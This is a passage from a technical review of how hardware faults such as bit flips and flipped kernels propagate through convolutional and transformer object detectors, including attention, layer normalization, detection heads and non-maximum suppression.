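Passarello changed one value in the output of a convolution and varied only the type of value that replaced it, to separate the effect of an error's size from that of its extent. A random value within the normal range of the feature map caused a critical error in 1.5% of cases. A value outside that range caused one in 47.9% of cases, and the detector lost about 36% of its detections on average. Replacing the value with NaN removed all detections every time.

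Passarello attributes the last result to NaN spreading from one convolution to the next until it fills the map. This explanation works for early layers, but too few convolutions follow the last layers for NaN to fill the map, and some of those layers serve only one of the three detection scales. The code that filters the boxes probably contributes to the loss of all detections.

Setting a single value to zero caused a critical error in 9.3% of cases, six times the rate for a random value within the normal range. This is hard to reconcile with the bit-flip experiments, in which Qutub and colleagues found that flips that reduce a number had no relevant effect. Zero is also an ordinary value in most feature maps, so the result needs confirmation from a second experiment.

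The extent of an error becomes important when the wrong values cover most of a channel. Passarello repeated the simulations with every wrong value drawn from the feature map's normal range. The table compares the shares of critical errors for the error patterns caused by single-thread faults.

| Pattern | Convolution method | Original values | Values within normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | Matrix multiplication | 24% | 1.5% |
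| Bullet wake | Matrix multiplication | 29% | 1.9% |
| Same row | Winograd | 35% | 2.0% |
| Several channels with a shared wrong position | Winograd | 42% | 4.7% |
| More than half of each affected channel | FFT | 59% | 17% |

For the smaller patterns, removing extreme values reduces the share of critical errors by a factor of more than ten. A network can apparently tolerate a wrong value within the normal range at one position, even in several channels, because the neighbouring positions still contain the correct features. When most of a channel is wrong, few correct neighbours remain. In the corresponding simulations of warp faults, full-channel errors within the normal range were critical in 22% to 29% of cases, depending on the convolution method.

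### Are early layers the most vulnerable?

Passarello concludes that YOLOv3's most critical layers lie before the connection at layer 61. That range includes most of the backbone, and the nearly constant rates do not show that the backbone's first layers are more critical than the rest. Early layers could plausibly be the most vulnerable, since every later layer depends on them and an error there can spread through the most layers.

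Ruospo and colleagues found a narrower effect in Tiny YOLO. They injected 7,128 to 9,604 stuck-at weight faults per layer, and only the first convolution was clearly more vulnerable than the others. This layer has 432 weights in 16 filters, so one faulty weight distorts one of 16 output channels, compared with one of 1,024 in the largest layer. A weight of 10^37 can ruin the output in either layer, but whether a milder fault matters may depend on how many channels are intact.

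The first layer's results also varied with the image. For a picture of several overlapping horses, the share of unsafe faults in that layer rose by 10%, and the faulty network detected a single sheep. With only seven test images, one difficult scene can strongly affect the average.

Ruospo and colleagues also report that convolutional layers were not much more vulnerable than fully connected ones. This comparison is doubtful because the two layers they list as fully connected have 884,736 and 65,280 weights, which exactly match the last two convolutions of Tiny YOLO (3 × 3 × 384 × 256 and 1 × 1 × 256 × 255).

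Syed and colleagues, by contrast, found no discernible pattern across the layers of YOLOv3 and SSD. With 10,000 inferences per layer and a fault rate of 3%, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to obscure a large trend.

Differences between the fault models could explain much of this disagreement. Syed and colleagues tested flips in sign and exponent bits, and the harmful ones mostly create enormous values. These values survive nearly all later operations, so it matters little how early in the network the error starts. How often flips in a layer cause harm then depends on how many of its numbers are one flip away from an enormous value, which need not change steadily with depth. The GPU faults in the other experiments produce many errors of ordinary size, whose effects can depend on pooling, skip connections and the number of remaining layers.

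The studies also use different measures. Syed and colleagues used a version of IVMOD, which misses small box shifts that the LVF and the rule of Ruospo and colleagues can detect.

The findings for YOLOv3 are also closer than they first appear. Passarello's rates were almost constant over the first 61 layers, so they show no clear trend there either. The findings differ for the later layers, where Passarello found a clear decline. None of the experiments supports a general rule that vulnerability falls steadily from the first layer to the last.

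### Flipped kernels in Faster R-CNN

A structural fault such as a flipped kernel can produce wrong values of ordinary size across an entire feature map. Li and colleagues tested this in a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid. The detector's AP on COCO was 0.38 without a fault. Flipping the kernels of one backbone layer lowered AP by 5 points in one test case and 9 in another. In a third, flipping the kernels of six layers lowered it to 0.08.

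Skip connections may explain why flipping a single layer did fairly little damage. Each ResNet block contains one 3 by 3 convolution, and the block's input also bypasses it. The third test case flipped kernels in all six blocks of one stage, so every block added wrong features to its input.

The smaller faults were hard to find. Li and colleagues gave an AI agent the weights, 200 labelled images and up to 50 runs of the model, each on up to 200 images. The agent had to decide whether the model was faulty and, if so, repair it. In both cases with one flipped layer, it declared the detector intact, after five and three runs. In the case with six flipped layers, it recognised that something was wrong but had not found the cause after 36 runs. It then tried to repair a fault that did not exist. In two image classifiers and a segmentation network, however, agents found and repaired flipped kernels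 every time they were the only fault.

Most of those other models contain a useful reference, the statistics in their batch normalization layers. If $v_{\ell,c}$ is the stored variance of channel $c$ in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{v}_{\ell,c}$ is the variance measured on new images, the typical deviation in that layer is

$$d_\ell = \operatorname*{median}_{c}\left|\log\frac{\hat{v}_{\ell,c}}{v_{\ell,c}}\right|$$

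In an intact model with matching statistics, $d_\ell$ is close to zero. If a fault halves or doubles the variance in most channels, $d_\ell$ rises to about 0.69. The first layer with an unusual $d_\ell$ is the place to start looking for the fault.

This method fails in Faster R-CNN because the detector's batch normalization statistics are frozen and do not match its activations. Even the intact detector deviates from its reference, so a flipped layer does not stand out. During training, the convolutions can adapt to the fixed rescaling even if the stored mean and variance describe the activations poorly. When Li and colleagues replaced the intact detector's stored statistics with newly measured ones, its AP fell from 0.38 to about 0.12. The smaller faults were not identified from AP either, because the agent measured it on a small set of labelled images and judged the shortfall to be within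 sampling variation.

This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test it directly by giving the agent correct statistics for the detector. They ran such a test on an image-classifying vision transformer, which has no stored statistics of this kind. Agents overlooked four of 12 faulty models without reference statistics and none with them.

After the experiments, Li and colleagues wrote a script that tried flipping all 3 by 3 kernels in a stage and checked whether the AP improved. This method repaired the detector with six flipped layers, but neither of the detectors with one flipped layer. If the original model is available, comparing the weights directly reveals even a single flipped layer, without relying on AP or activation statistics.

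## Errors in transformer attention

One wrong activation can affect every position in the image through a single attention layer, compared with at most nine positions through a 3 by 3 convolution. The size of the error at each position depends on where in the attention calculation the error starts.

DETR-family detectors flatten the backbone's feature maps into a list of tokens, one for each position. Each token is a vector, typically of 256 numbers. The encoder relates the tokens to one another, and the decoder combines them with the object queries to produce boxes. Besides attention, each encoder and decoder layer has a feed-forward part, which passes each token separately through two linear layers.

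### One wrong number in ordinary attention

An attention layer multiplies the matrix $X$, which has one row per token, by three weight matrices. The results are the queries $Q = XW_Q$, the keys $K = XW_K$ and the values $V = XW_V$. The layer then computes

$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d$ is the number of channels in a query or key. The score $Z_{ts}$ measures how well the query of token $t$ matches the key of token $s$. Softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so row $t$ of the output $O$ is a weighted average of all the value vectors. Most models run several of these calculations in parallel, as separate "heads", and a further linear layer, the output projection, combines their results.

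Suppose a fault adds an error $\delta$ to channel $j$ of token $a$. The immediate effect depends on which of the three matrices contains the wrong number:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{query:}\quad & \Delta Z_{as} = \delta K_{sj}/\sqrt{d} \quad \text{for every } s\\
\text{key:}\quad & \Delta Z_{ta} = \delta Q_{tj}/\sqrt{d} \quad \text{for every } t\\
\text{value:}\quad & \Delta O_{tj} = \delta A_{ta} \quad \text{for every } t
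\end{aligned}$$

An error in the query of token $a$ changes one row of scores and therefore one row of the output, so only token $a$ is wrong until the next layer. An error in its key changes one column of scores. Because the weights in each row must add up to 1, the wrong score also shifts the other weights in its row, and every output row changes. An error in its value leaves the weights correct but affects every output row in proportion to that row's weight for token $a$.

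For an 800 by 1,088 pixel image, DETR's encoder processes 25 × 34 = 850 tokens. If each token spreads its attention evenly, each weight is about 0.0012. An error of 1 in a value then adds only about 0.0012 to each output row, while an error of 10^19 adds about 10^16.

### What softmax limits

Softmax computes each weight as

$$A_{ts} = \frac{e^{Z_{ts}}}{\sum_r e^{Z_{tr}}}$$

With four tokens and equal scores, every weight is 0.25. The table shows what happens when a fault changes the first score.

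| Error in the first score | Resulting weights |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 |
| 10^19 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| −10^19 | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Infinity or NaN | NaN, NaN, NaN, NaN |

A finite error in an attention score, however large, still leaves the output as an average of correct value vectors. The average may be weighted incorrectly, but its numbers are of ordinary size, so a range check would not detect the error.

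If a large error occurs in element $j$ of token $a$'s key, each token $t$ whose $Q_{tj}$ has the same sign as the error gives all its attention to $a$. If the signs differ, $t$ attends only to the remaining tokens. The error affects only one head, so the other heads still supply correct information.

A large error in a weight of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ affects every row of a head's attention matrix. The product of the query and key values in the affected channel then dominates every score, so nearly every row puts all its attention on one of two tokens, those with the largest and smallest key values in that channel. The head therefore no longer distinguishes between the objects in the image.

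The limit does not apply to infinity and NaN. Standard implementations subtract the largest score in a row before they compute the exponentials, and infinity minus infinity is NaN, so a bad query can turn one token into NaN. In the next layer, that token's key makes every row of scores NaN. Two layers of ordinary attention are therefore enough to turn every token in the image into NaN.

Softmax also does nothing about errors in the values, because the multiplication by $V$ comes after it.

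### How layer normalization can erase a token

After attention, the layer adds the result to its input and applies layer normalization. For each token, this operation computes

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the token's own numbers, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned. Unlike batch normalization with stored statistics, it recalculates the mean and variance in every inference, so an error affects them too.

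Suppose one of a token's 256 numbers is an enormous $M$ and the others are negligible beside it. The mean is $M/256$ and the standard deviation is $M\sqrt{255}/256$. Layer normalization, before its learned rescaling, therefore turns $M$ into $\sqrt{255}$, or about 16, and each of the other numbers into $-1/\sqrt{255}$, or about −0.06. These values don't depend on $M$ or on what the other 255 numbers contained, so the token ends up the same whether it stood for a pedestrian or for empty road.

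A moderate error does less harm. If the other numbers have a standard deviation of 1, an entry of 20 becomes about 12.5 and the others shrink to about 63% of their normal size. Numbers above about 1.8 × 10^19 overflow FP32 when the layer squares them to compute the variance. In a direct implementation, this also erases the token, because dividing by infinity gives zeros and leaves only the learned $\beta_i$.

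Layer normalization turns a token with a huge error into one of ordinary size with no useful content. Losing one token out of 850 this way may matter little. A huge error in a value vector is much more serious because it reaches every token. The output projection multiplies the wrong channel by a fixed set of 256 weights, so the error points in the same direction in every token and differs only in size. Layer normalization removes the difference in size, so the decoder receives practically identical tokens at every position, although no number in them is extreme.

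DETR and its usual descendants normalize after adding the input, so the skip connection does not carry an enormous value into later layers. Standard vision transformers for classification normalize before each attention or feed-forward part, so their skip connections can carry the value through all the remaining layers. This difference is one reason for caution when applying classifier results to detectors.

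### Faults in deformable attention

DINO-DETR and many other recent detectors use deformable attention, in which each query reads only a few points of the feature maps. In slightly adapted notation, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, give its output for query $q$ as

$$o_q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}\, v(p_q + \Delta p_{qk})$$

Here $p_q$ is a reference point in the image, $\Delta p_{qk}$ is a learned offset from it, $v$ is the map of values, and the $K$ weights $A_{qk}$ add up to 1. A common configuration has eight heads, four feature-map scales and four points per scale, so each head reads 16 points per query, and the eight heads together read 128. A point rarely falls exactly on a grid position, so the layer interpolates between the four nearest positions.

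Deformable attention uses four linear layers. The first computes the sampling offsets from the query. The second computes the attention weights, also from the query alone rather than by comparing it with keys. The third, the value projection, transforms the feature maps before they are sampled, and the fourth, the output projection, combines the results from the attention heads.

| Layer | One wrong activation | One wrong weight | Limit on a finite error |
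|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling offsets | Moves one of a query's 128 points | Moves the same point for every query | The point reads the wrong place, or zero outside the map |
| Attention weights | Shifts the 16 weights in one head of one query | Shifts the weights in one head of every query | The weights stay between 0 and 1 |
| Value projection | Corrupts one channel at one position | Corrupts one channel at every position | None |
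| Output projection | Corrupts one number in one token | Corrupts one number in every token | None before layer normalization |

An error in the value at one position spreads less in deformable attention than in ordinary attention, because it reaches only the queries that sample near that position instead of all queries. A faulty weight in the value projection removes this advantage because it corrupts a channel at every position. In the output projection, one enormous weight can cause the following layer normalization to erase every token's content.

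When Syed and colleagues flipped bits in the sampling-offset layer of an attention block, 12% of the inferences became faulty. This suggests that the offsets are not the safest place for a fault, even though a misplaced point is only one of 16 in its attention head. Clipping extreme values at the output projection prevented most of these failures, which means that many errors exceeded the expected limits.

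NaN values could explain this. Syed and colleagues flipped only the sign and exponent bits, so one flip in nine (11%) hit the top exponent bit. In an offset between 1 and 2, this flip produces NaN, which can pass through the interpolation. Their metric counts NaN as a fault even if no box changes. The similarity between 11% and 12% may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with one bit position causing most of the failures.

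### Layer-by-layer results for DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR

Syed and colleagues' experiments are the main direct evidence on faults in detection transformers. The researchers compared DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, a design derived from it that needs less computation, with the convolutional detectors YOLOv3 and SSD. They used images from COCO and two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K. They ran 50,000 inferences with randomly placed faults for each setting, and another 10,000 for each targeted layer. They tested single bit flips and, separately, ten flips at once.

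The table shows DINO-DETR's results for single bit flips at random places in its attention layers. The last column is based on the assumption that flips in the 23 mantissa bits are harmless, as Qutub and colleagues found.

| Dataset | Fault in | AP50 | Faulty inferences, nine highest bits | Faulty inferences, rescaled to 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Activation | 86.9% → 82.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
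| KITTI | Weight | 86.9% → 81.6% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| BDD100K | Activation | 65.9% → 63.1% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| BDD100K | Weight | 65.9% → 62.2% | 8.6% | 2.4% |

Weight faults did more harm than activation faults on both datasets, as in the convolutional detectors that Qutub and colleagues tested. The types of failure were also similar. In an example from COCO, a single bit flip in one of DINO-DETR's attention layers filled the image with ghost objects, and other faults erased correct detections.

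The layer-by-layer campaign covered the 48 linear layers of deformable attention, four in each of the six encoder and six decoder blocks. For activation faults, each type of layer had a similar profile across the blocks on all three datasets and in both models. Syed and colleagues found no such regularity in YOLOv3 or SSD.

The profiles for weight faults depended on the type of attention. Lite-DETR uses a key-aware variant, which also uses the features at the sampled points to compute the attention weights. Weight faults affected its encoder and decoder differently from those of DINO-DETR, but the two models had similar activation-fault profiles.

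This stability would let engineers measure a model's weak layers once and reuse the result after retraining it on new images. Syed and colleagues compared finished models on three datasets but did not follow one model through successive updates, so their conclusion that the vulnerabilities remain stable under continual learning goes beyond their evidence. The two detectors are also closely related, so the results do not show that transformers in general have stable vulnerability profiles.

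### Are transformer detectors more resilient?

Syed and colleagues conclude that transformer detectors withstand bit flips better than convolutional ones, but their paper's introduction describes self-attention and large linear layers as "particularly vulnerable" because an error can spread through them.

The main difficulty is that the experiments compared different parts of the detectors. In YOLOv3 and SSD, they injected faults into convolutions, which make up nearly the whole network, but in the transformers, they injected them only into linear layers in the attention blocks. The comparison left out DINO-DETR's convolutional backbone.

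Four layers in each of 12 blocks account for all 48 layers, which indicates that the feed-forward parts were also missing, as was the ordinary self-attention in the decoder, through which the object queries exchange information before they attend to the image. Syed and colleagues do not state these omissions, and their layer numbering is inconsistent, since some of their illustrations mention a 50th and a 51st layer. PyTorch's built-in attention module may have contributed to the omissions, because a hook on its output projection never runs.

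With the usual settings for DINO-DETR, the 48 attention layers contain about 2.8 million weights, or 6% of the model's 48 million parameters. The feed-forward parts of the encoder and decoder contain about 12.6 million (26%), and a ResNet-50 backbone contains about half of the total. A low fault rate in the attention layers is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a random weight fault anywhere in the detector.

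The restriction to nine bits affects the comparison less, because it applied to both types of detector. After rescaling, DINO-DETR's rates of 1.6% to 2.4% fall within the range that Qutub and colleagues found for convolutional detectors. Differences in models, images and injected layers make this comparison rough, but it shows no clear advantage for transformers.

Syed and colleagues plot the results for each layer but do not state the average difference between the two families. Their data may well show that a flip in an attention layer is less harmful than one in a convolution. To show the same for complete detectors, an experiment would have to inject faults into the backbone, the feed-forward parts, all types of attention and the detection heads.

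It is also unclear how far the results apply to newer designs. RT-DETR, a real-time transformer detector, applies ordinary attention only to its coarsest feature map and uses deformable attention in the decoder. No comparable layer-by-layer injection campaign on RT-DETR seems to exist, so the profiles of DINO-DETR's encoder are at best an indirect guide to it.

### Evidence from image classifiers

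Researchers have studied faults in vision transformers for image classification in more detail, and their results help make up for the missing feed-forward injections. These models cut the image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and treat each patch as a token.

In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared four INT8 transformers with two INT8 ResNets on 10,000 ImageNet images. They flipped bits in the results of multiplications and additions. ResNet-18 began to lose accuracy at a bit error rate of about 3 × 10^-10, while two of the transformers, Swin-T and CaiT, began to lose accuracy at about 9 × 10^-10. The transformers' accuracy also fell more gradually.

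Xue and colleagues ranked the parts of a model by keeping one part at a time free of faults and measuring how much accuracy this restored. Protecting the feed-forward parts helped most, and much more than protecting attention. They attribute the difference mainly to softmax, which keeps the attention weights between 0 and 1.

Softmax can explain only part of this ranking, because it does not limit errors in the values or in the output projection. The number of faults also matters. In a standard vision transformer, the feed-forward parts perform nearly twice as many multiplications as the attention parts, so at the same error rate they receive nearly twice as many faults. The ranking therefore shows where protection helps most, but not whether a single fault is more harmful there. For DINO-DETR, it still suggests that Syed and colleagues left out an important source of failures.

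*Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* tests faults in the query, key and value projection matrices separately, flipping bits in their INT8 weights and repeating every test ten times. In the two base-size models, faults in the value matrix of the first layer reduced accuracy more than faults in the query or key matrix. This agrees with the attention formula, in which value errors go directly into the output while query and key errors first pass through softmax. In the large models, however, all three matrices were about equally insensitive to faults.

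The same study found that the first encoder layer was especially sensitive. Within that layer, errors in the attention output projection had a particularly large effect, even though it has a quarter as many weights as each feed-forward matrix and so received fewer flips at the same error rate. In the middle and later layers, errors in the feed-forward matrices had a larger effect. Bypassing whole layers gave a similar pattern, so the layers most sensitive to faults were broadly those the model needed most.

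In *ALBERTA*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023) injected single-bit flips into the activations of DeiT, an efficiently trained vision transformer. The final layer, which computes the class scores, was the weakest point, accounting for close to half of all changed classifications. In the base-size model, 22 of the 50 layers had no flips that changed the predicted class during a campaign of 102,400 injections. The change in the model's loss, a more sensitive measure, also showed that the layers from the third to the eighth block were very resilient.

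Liu and colleagues considered only errors that kept an activation within the range seen in fault-free runs, assuming that a range check would catch the rest. This excluded the very large values that caused most of the damage in other bit-flip experiments. They also could not inject faults into the products $QK^\top$ and $AV$, because PyTorch hooks do not reach them. They found that many transformer layers tolerate moderate errors, which is consistent with the first layer being highly sensitive to other kinds of faults.

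The studies disagree about whether larger models are more robust. *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* found that they tended to be, and Liu and colleagues estimated that a fault had a 0.98% chance of changing the output of DeiT's base version, compared with 2.49% for the tiny version. In *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in the FP32 weights of nine models that classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They found that larger models lost accuracy sooner.

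The results conflict partly because the studies count faults differently. At a given bit error rate, a larger model receives more flips, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the effect of one fault at a time. The number format may explain the rest. Many small errors in INT8 weights can partly cancel out in a large model, but in FP32 a few damaging exponent flips may ruin it, and a larger model is more likely to receive them.

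Swin, which computes attention within small windows of the image, also ranks differently across studies. Xue and colleagues found Swin-T among the more resilient models, while Baradaran and colleagues found the Swin family more vulnerable than ViT and DeiT. Baradaran and colleagues never flipped the top exponent bit, to avoid persistent NaN and infinite values, so they left out the flips that caused almost all the damaging weight faults in Qutub and colleagues' detectors.

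These disagreements make the classifier results a limited guide to detectors. The results support testing the feed-forward parts and the view that value errors are more dangerous than query and key errors, but they do not reliably rank layers by depth. A classifier also outputs only one label, so it cannot show whether a fault moves a box, removes it or adds a new one.

### Wrong attention without extreme values

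Softmax keeps attention weights within their normal range even when the attention pattern is wrong, but a wrong pattern can still ruin the detections if it affects enough tokens. Jayasundara and colleagues showed this by changing the input image instead of the network. Their attack changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, which is practically invisible. It optimises these changes in ten steps, solely to push the encoder's attention scores at the detected objects toward a chosen wrong pattern, and uses no information about how the boxes change.

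The experiments tested four error patterns. Dispersion spreads attention evenly over all positions. Re-ranking reverses the order of the scores, permutation shuffles them, and peak suppression moves the highest score to the position that had the lowest. Peak suppression resembles a bit flip that gives one irrelevant token all the attention. The table shows the detectors' AP on COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

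| Change to the image | DINO-DETR | DETR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 42.1% |
| Random noise of the same maximum size | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Dispersion | 4.73% | 0.97% |
| Re-ranking | 1.44% | 1.28% |
| Permutation | 9.22% | 2.58% |
| Peak suppression | 1.59% | 2.48% |

The collapse occurred both in DETR, which uses ordinary attention, and in DINO-DETR, which uses deformable attention, so it does not depend on one attention formula. Noise alone hardly affected either detector, so it does not explain the collapse. But the altered image also changes the backbone's features, and the attack does not separate their effect from that of attention. The attack targets all heads at every detected object, whereas a single bad key disturbs one head in one layer. The results therefore show what a widespread attention error can do, but not how often a random bit flip would cause one.

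Jayasundara and colleagues also aimed the attack at each of DETR's six encoder layers separately. AP fell to 0.97% when they targeted the last layer and to between 2.57% and 7.36% for the other five. They attribute the difference to the last layer's direct connection to the decoder. In every case the disturbance entered through the image and passed through the whole backbone and encoder, so these results do not rank the layers by their vulnerability to hardware faults.

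## Errors in detection heads and post-processing

An error that reaches the detection head may disappear when the detector filters its candidates, or it may change the final detections in one of five ways.

| Failure | Typical cause | Change in IVMOD's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost box | The score of a background candidate rises above the threshold | One more false box |
| Missed object | The object's score falls, its candidate drops out early, or another box suppresses it | One more miss |
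| Displaced or resized box | The coordinates are wrong, or a badly placed box outranks a good one | One false box and one miss if the IoU falls below 0.5, otherwise none |
| Wrong class | Another class takes over the box | One false box and one miss |
| Changed score | A score changes without crossing the threshold | None |

The type of failure does not reliably show which part of the head went wrong. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified the component responsible for each object that Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet missed. When the output contained only a badly placed box for an object, the cause was usually the classifier, not the part that computes coordinates. These were ordinary mistakes by intact models, but errors from hardware faults pass through the same components.

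### Wrong coordinates

YOLOv3 computes the width of a box from the anchor's width as $b_w = p_w e^{t_w}$, so an error $\delta$ in $t_w$ multiplies the width by $e^\delta$. The table shows the effect on a box 116 pixels wide, the width of one of YOLOv3's anchors. The last column assumes that the centre and height stay correct and that nothing clips the box at the image edge.

| Error in $t_w$ | Width multiplied by | New width (pixels) | IoU with the correct box |
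|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 128 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 2.01 | 234 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 857 | 0.14 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.6 million | Practically 0 |

An error of 0.7 in $t_w$ is enough to turn a perfect box into a false positive. In FP32, $e^{t_w}$ overflows to infinity once $t_w$ exceeds about 88.7.

Redmon and Farhadi's formula has no upper limit, but some implementations clamp $t_w$ before computing the exponential. Detectron2 and torchvision, PyTorch's computer-vision library, cap it at $\ln(1000/16)$, or about 4.1, by default, so a box can be at most 62.5 times as wide as its anchor. This prevents infinite widths, but a 116-pixel anchor can still grow to 7,250 pixels and fill any ordinary image. The clamp has no lower limit, so a large negative error shrinks the box to practically zero width. This may explain some of the boxes without width or height that Qutub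 and colleagues observed.

The effect of position errors depends more on the detector's design. YOLOv3's sigmoid keeps a box's centre within its grid cell. The coarsest grid has 32-pixel cells, so an error can move a box centred in its cell by at most 16 pixels, which lowers the IoU of a 116-pixel box to 0.76. The finest grid has 8-pixel cells, and its smallest anchor is 10 pixels wide. A 4-pixel shift lowers the IoU of a box that size to 0.43, so the same type of error can make the detector miss a distant pedestrian but not a nearby car.

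RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN compute a box's horizontal centre as $x = x_a + w_a t_x$, where $x_a$ and $w_a$ are the anchor's centre and width. In Faster R-CNN's second stage, the proposed region replaces the anchor. $t_x$ is unbounded, and an error of 2 in it moves the box by two anchor widths, usually completely off the object. DETR and its descendants apply a sigmoid to all four box coordinates, which are fractions of the image's width or height. Adding 2 to the width before the sigmoid enlarges a box from 10% of the image width to 45%, and no finite error can make the box wider than the image.

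A faulty weight in the last box layer can distort boxes of every class or of only one, depending on the detector. RetinaNet uses the same coordinates for every class, so one faulty weight can distort all boxes from one anchor shape, whatever they contain. The Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues tested has four coordinate outputs for each class, so a faulty weight distorts boxes of only one class.

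### How score functions pass on errors

A classifier first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. RetinaNet converts each logit $z$ into a score separately with the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a logit of −2.9. A background anchor with a score of 0.01 has a logit of −4.6, so an error of 1.7 lifts it over the threshold. An object with a score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2 and is lost only if an error lowers the logit by more than 5.1. In this example, a smaller error is needed to create a low-scoring false detection than to remove a high-scoring object.

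The biases in RetinaNet's last classification layer could also be unusually sensitive. Lin and colleagues set them to −4.6 at the start of training so that every anchor begins with a score of about 0.01. If a trained bias is still close to this value, flipping its top exponent bit from 1 to 0 reduces it to almost zero. Background scores for one class and one anchor shape would then rise from 0.01 to 0.5 across the whole image. This would be an exception to Qutub and colleagues' finding that flips from 1 to 0 are harmless. No experiment has confirmed the effect, and a campaign that injects faults at random would almost never hit one of these biases, because with 80 classes and nine anchors the layer has only 720.

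YOLOv3 multiplies an objectness score by a class score, both of which come from sigmoids. An error that lowers either factor enough removes the object. A ghost appears only if both factors are high. According to Redmon and Farhadi, however, candidates without an object contribute only to the objectness part of the training error. Training therefore does not directly push their class scores down, so an error that raises objectness alone may be enough to create a ghost.

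Faster R-CNN's second stage uses softmax over all classes plus a background class, so each region's scores add up to 1. Suppose a region has an object logit of 5 and a background logit of 0, and the other classes are negligible. The object's score is $e^5/(e^5+e^0)$, or 0.993. If a fault raises the background logit to 6, the object's score falls to 0.27, although its logit has not changed. The box still passes a score threshold of 0.05 but not one of 0.5.

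The two functions also respond differently when the logit of a wrong class is much too high. With softmax, that class takes probability away from the correct one, and the detector outputs the wrong label. With separate sigmoids, the correct class keeps its score, and the detector can output two boxes with different labels at the same place. IVMOD counts an additional false box in both cases, but a miss only with softmax.

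An enormous positive feature value widens the difference between sigmoid and softmax classifiers. It changes each class's logit in proportion to the weight that connects the feature to that class. With sigmoids, every class with a positive weight gets a score of almost 1. If half the weights are positive, one wrong feature in front of RetinaNet's last layer can push about 360 of the 720 scores at a single position to almost 1. With softmax, at most one class per region can exceed 0.5, and if the background has the largest weight, the detector misses the object.

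### Proposals and object queries

Miller and colleagues report that, for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN passes only 1,000 proposals to its second stage, while RetinaNet classifies all of its 163,206 anchors.

If an error raises the objectness of a few thousand patches of road, these patches can fill all 1,000 proposal slots and displace the proposals for real cars. The second stage then never examines those cars. It can still correctly classify the patches as background if their features are intact, in which case the output has missed cars but no false detections.

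Faster R-CNN reports an object that isn't there only if both the proposal network and the classifier make an error, while an error in either one is enough to miss a real object. The two stages are not independent, because a strong error in the backbone's feature map can cause errors in both.

Transformer detectors have a similar bottleneck. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) introduced RT-DETR, which uses a fixed number of the encoder's highest-scoring features as the initial object queries. Many earlier DETR variants also select queries by score. If an error inflates the scores of background features, those features can displace the features of a real object. This resembles losing a proposal, although the remaining queries can still attend to the whole image in the decoder and may find the object.

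The fixed number of queries also limits the number of false boxes, but the original DETR has 100 queries and DINO-DETR usually has 900, which is enough to cover a street scene with them. These detectors don't remove duplicates, so if two queries predict the same object after a fault, both predictions appear in the output.

### Thresholds and duplicate removal

Raising the score threshold removes ghosts with low scores but makes real objects with modest scores easier to lose. RetinaNet's limit of 1,000 candidates per pyramid level caps the number of ghosts, but if more than 1,000 false candidates on one level have scores near 1, they crowd out the real objects on that level. Qutub and colleagues allowed at most 1,000 detections per image, and some faults produced that many. Crowding may therefore explain why YOLOv3 lost some of the objects in images full of ghosts.

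Non-maximum suppression (NMS), the usual way to remove duplicate detections, treats each class separately and discards any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds a set limit, often 0.5. If a fault creates hundreds of false detections of one class on top of one another, NMS reduces them to a few. False detections in separate places or of different classes survive. Boxes with zero area also survive, because their overlap with other boxes is zero.

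NMS can also turn a wrong score into a wrong position. Suppose a car extends from pixel 0 to pixel 100 horizontally, and two candidate boxes have the correct height:

| Candidate | Extent (pixels) | IoU with the car | Fault-free score | Score with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good box | 10–110 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Poor box | 40–140 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The two boxes have an IoU of 0.54 with each other, so NMS keeps only the one with the higher score. The fault makes this the poor box instead of the good one, and the evaluation counts a false box and a missed car although every coordinate is correct. Miller and colleagues call this mechanism a classifier calibration failure, since NMS works well only if the best-placed boxes also have the highest scores.

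### Why YOLOv3 produced ghosts and Faster R-CNN lost objects

In Qutub and colleagues' experiments, faults created many ghost objects in YOLOv3 and fewer in RetinaNet, while nearly all of Faster R-CNN's errors were missed objects. They attribute Faster R-CNN's resistance to ghosts to its architecture, but did not test which part is responsible.

One possible explanation, based on the mechanisms above, is that YOLOv3 and RetinaNet score every candidate directly with sigmoids, so a spreading error can create many high scores at once. In Faster R-CNN, an error can remove a real object's proposal, while the second stage rejects most false proposals and softmax allows few labels per region. The average score of Faster R-CNN's boxes also hardly changed under faults, as one would expect if some objects dropped out early and the rest passed through undisturbed.

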